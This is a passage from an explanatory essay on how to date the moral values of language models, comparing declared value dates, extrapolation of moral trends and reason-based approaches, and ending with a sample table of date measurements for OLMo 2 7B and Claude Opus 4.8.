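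Another approach is to choose a date, announce it and revise it on a schedule, much as a publisher issues new editions of a textbook. Users would know which date's values the model was meant to follow, and a change in values would be a public decision instead of a side effect of new training data. Critics can object that the choice is arbitrary, and that announcing the values of 2024 doesn't make them worth following. Defenders can answer that every model's defaults come from somewhere, and that people can criticise a declared choice more easily than a hidden one. Anthropic already publishes a description of the values it intends Claude to have, and it could date and revise that description in this way. However, the date would describe the company's intentions, and only tests could show whether the model matched them.

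Qiu and colleagues argue for a third approach, in which a model learns how moral views change. Their main worry is lock-in. A model trained on present-day preferences also learns the moral blind spots of the present, and could make them harder to correct if it influences enough people. They give the abolition of slavery as an example of the kind of progress that lock-in could prevent.

Their proposed method predicts future preferences from past ones. In its second-order form, the prediction for the next century satisfies

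next − 2 × current + previous = 0

so a preference that rose from 0.4 to 0.5 would continue to 0.6. Qiu and colleagues compared prediction with simply following each century's preferences, and scored the results by their similarity to later centuries, with 45 as the maximum. With DPO, following scored 31.7 and the best prediction scored 31.3. With an older training method, prediction was ahead by 29.5 to 23.3. Prediction therefore helped only with the method that did worse overall, and they describe the results as exploratory. The historical preferences also came from the century models, which reflect historical values poorly.

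A deeper problem is that the scoring rewards similarity to later centuries and so treats whatever came later as better, although Qiu and colleagues write that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. Values can also change direction. Daryani and colleagues cite research showing that several former Soviet countries moved towards traditional and survival values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. Extrapolating the trend from before the collapse would have predicted this shift badly, and the trend from just after it would have been a poor guide to moral progress. A more modest version seems easier to defend, in which a model could use past changes to identify views that may not last and express them with less confidence.

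The evidence for lock-in is also limited. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, people who used Talkie were not significantly more likely than those who used GPT-5.5 to report reconsidering their own values. But the experiment covered a single session with a model presented as a voice from 1930, which is very different from years of advice from a trusted assistant.

The fourth position is that public opinion is not a moral standard at any date. If majority approval made a practice right, the first opponents of slavery would have been wrong until enough people agreed with them. On this view, a model's values should rest on the best available reasons, not on surveys, which only record what people thought. But somebody has to decide which reasons are best, and a handful of developers may be a worse authority than the public. Qiu and colleagues mention AI-assisted moral philosophy as an alternative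 to their method, partly because it might produce new moral ideas instead of extending old trends. Such an AI, though, would also have learned what counts as a good argument from text of a particular period.

A developer doesn't have to take the same position on every subject. Someone who asks how to address a stranger, or whom to invite to a wedding, mostly wants to know current local custom. A poll is much less relevant to whether a group of people deserves equal treatment. Measuring how closely a model matches public opinion is useful even to those who reject opinion as a standard. If a model's supposedly reasoned judgements all matched the majority view of the decade its training examples came from, that would be a reason to doubt the reasoning.

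### A sample date stamp

A date stamp can list only test results and leave the moral question open. No study covered here has results for every entry on a single model. OLMo 2 7B is a reasonable example because van Adrichem and colleagues measured several kinds of date for it.

| Entry | Result | Test | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | December 2023 | Published date | Does not show how well the data covers the last months |
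| Facts | September 2018 | Version of Wikipedia that the model predicts best | Middle of what may be a wide range; measures wording, not recall of facts or news |
| Stated year | 2023 | Ten prompts with no date | All ten gave 2023, with an average probability of 53% |
| Year implied by verb tense | 2024 | First year for which the model prefers present or future tense | A version of the test with months gave January 2029 |
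| Attitudes attributed to populations | Not measured | Survey questions about a country, with no year | Unknown |
| Direct moral judgements | Not measured | No established test | Unknown |
| Unasked moral assumptions | Not measured | No established test | Unknown |

The stamp should also specify the version of the model. Here the stated year comes from the model after supervised fine-tuning, but the results for facts and tense come from the model before fine-tuning. A developer should run every test on the version that people use. It would also help to report what happens when a prompt supplies a different year. In that test, the fine-tuned model stated the new year for all 351 target years, but its verb tense matched for only 15.7% of them.

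For the attitudes entry, the best available example is a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Daryani and colleagues tested on 36 countries:

- **Result:** when the prompt names no year, the model's descriptions fit the latest survey best on average, but that survey was the closest match for only 36% of the countries.
- **Estimated lag:** 7.0 years behind the latest survey, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 9.3 years. Random errors alone could produce a lag this long.
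- **Survey used:** wave 7 of the World Values Survey, carried out between 2017 and 2023.
- **Age of the survey in December 2026:** roughly three to nine years, depending on the country.
- **Scope:** descriptions of national populations, not the model's own judgements.

The age of the survey can matter as much as the lag. For a country last surveyed in 2018, subtracting the estimated seven-year lag gives 2011. That is fifteen years before 2026, and eight of those years come from the age of the survey. Publishing 2011 as the date for that country would be a mistake, because the estimated lag is an average over many countries.

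The stamp also has to name the survey, because a new survey can change the lag even if the model stays the same. If the country took part in a new survey in 2025 and the model's answer still fitted 2011 best, the lag would grow from seven years to fourteen.

The entry for direct judgements needs a different method, because a single judgement usually matches majority opinion in many years. Suppose, using invented dates, that a majority came to accept one practice in 1975, a second in 1995 and a third in 2012, and has accepted each ever since. If a model accepts only the first two, its judgements match majority opinion from 1995 to 2012. A developer could narrow that range by asking more questions. If a model accepts the third practice but rejects the first, its judgements match no year. If its judgements often conflicted in this way, it would be wrong to give them a single date.

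The assumptions a model makes without being asked are even harder to date, because surveys record opinions and not advice. A developer could write pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as whether the husband or the wife has been offered a job in another city, and see whether the model's advice changes. To date any differences, researchers would need a record of the advice people gave at the time, perhaps from newspaper columns and parenting manuals, and human readers to compare it with the model's. The Polish study gives an idea of the work involved. Its developer read only a tenth of the passages that mentioned a group, and the automated judges disagreed too much to be used for the rest.
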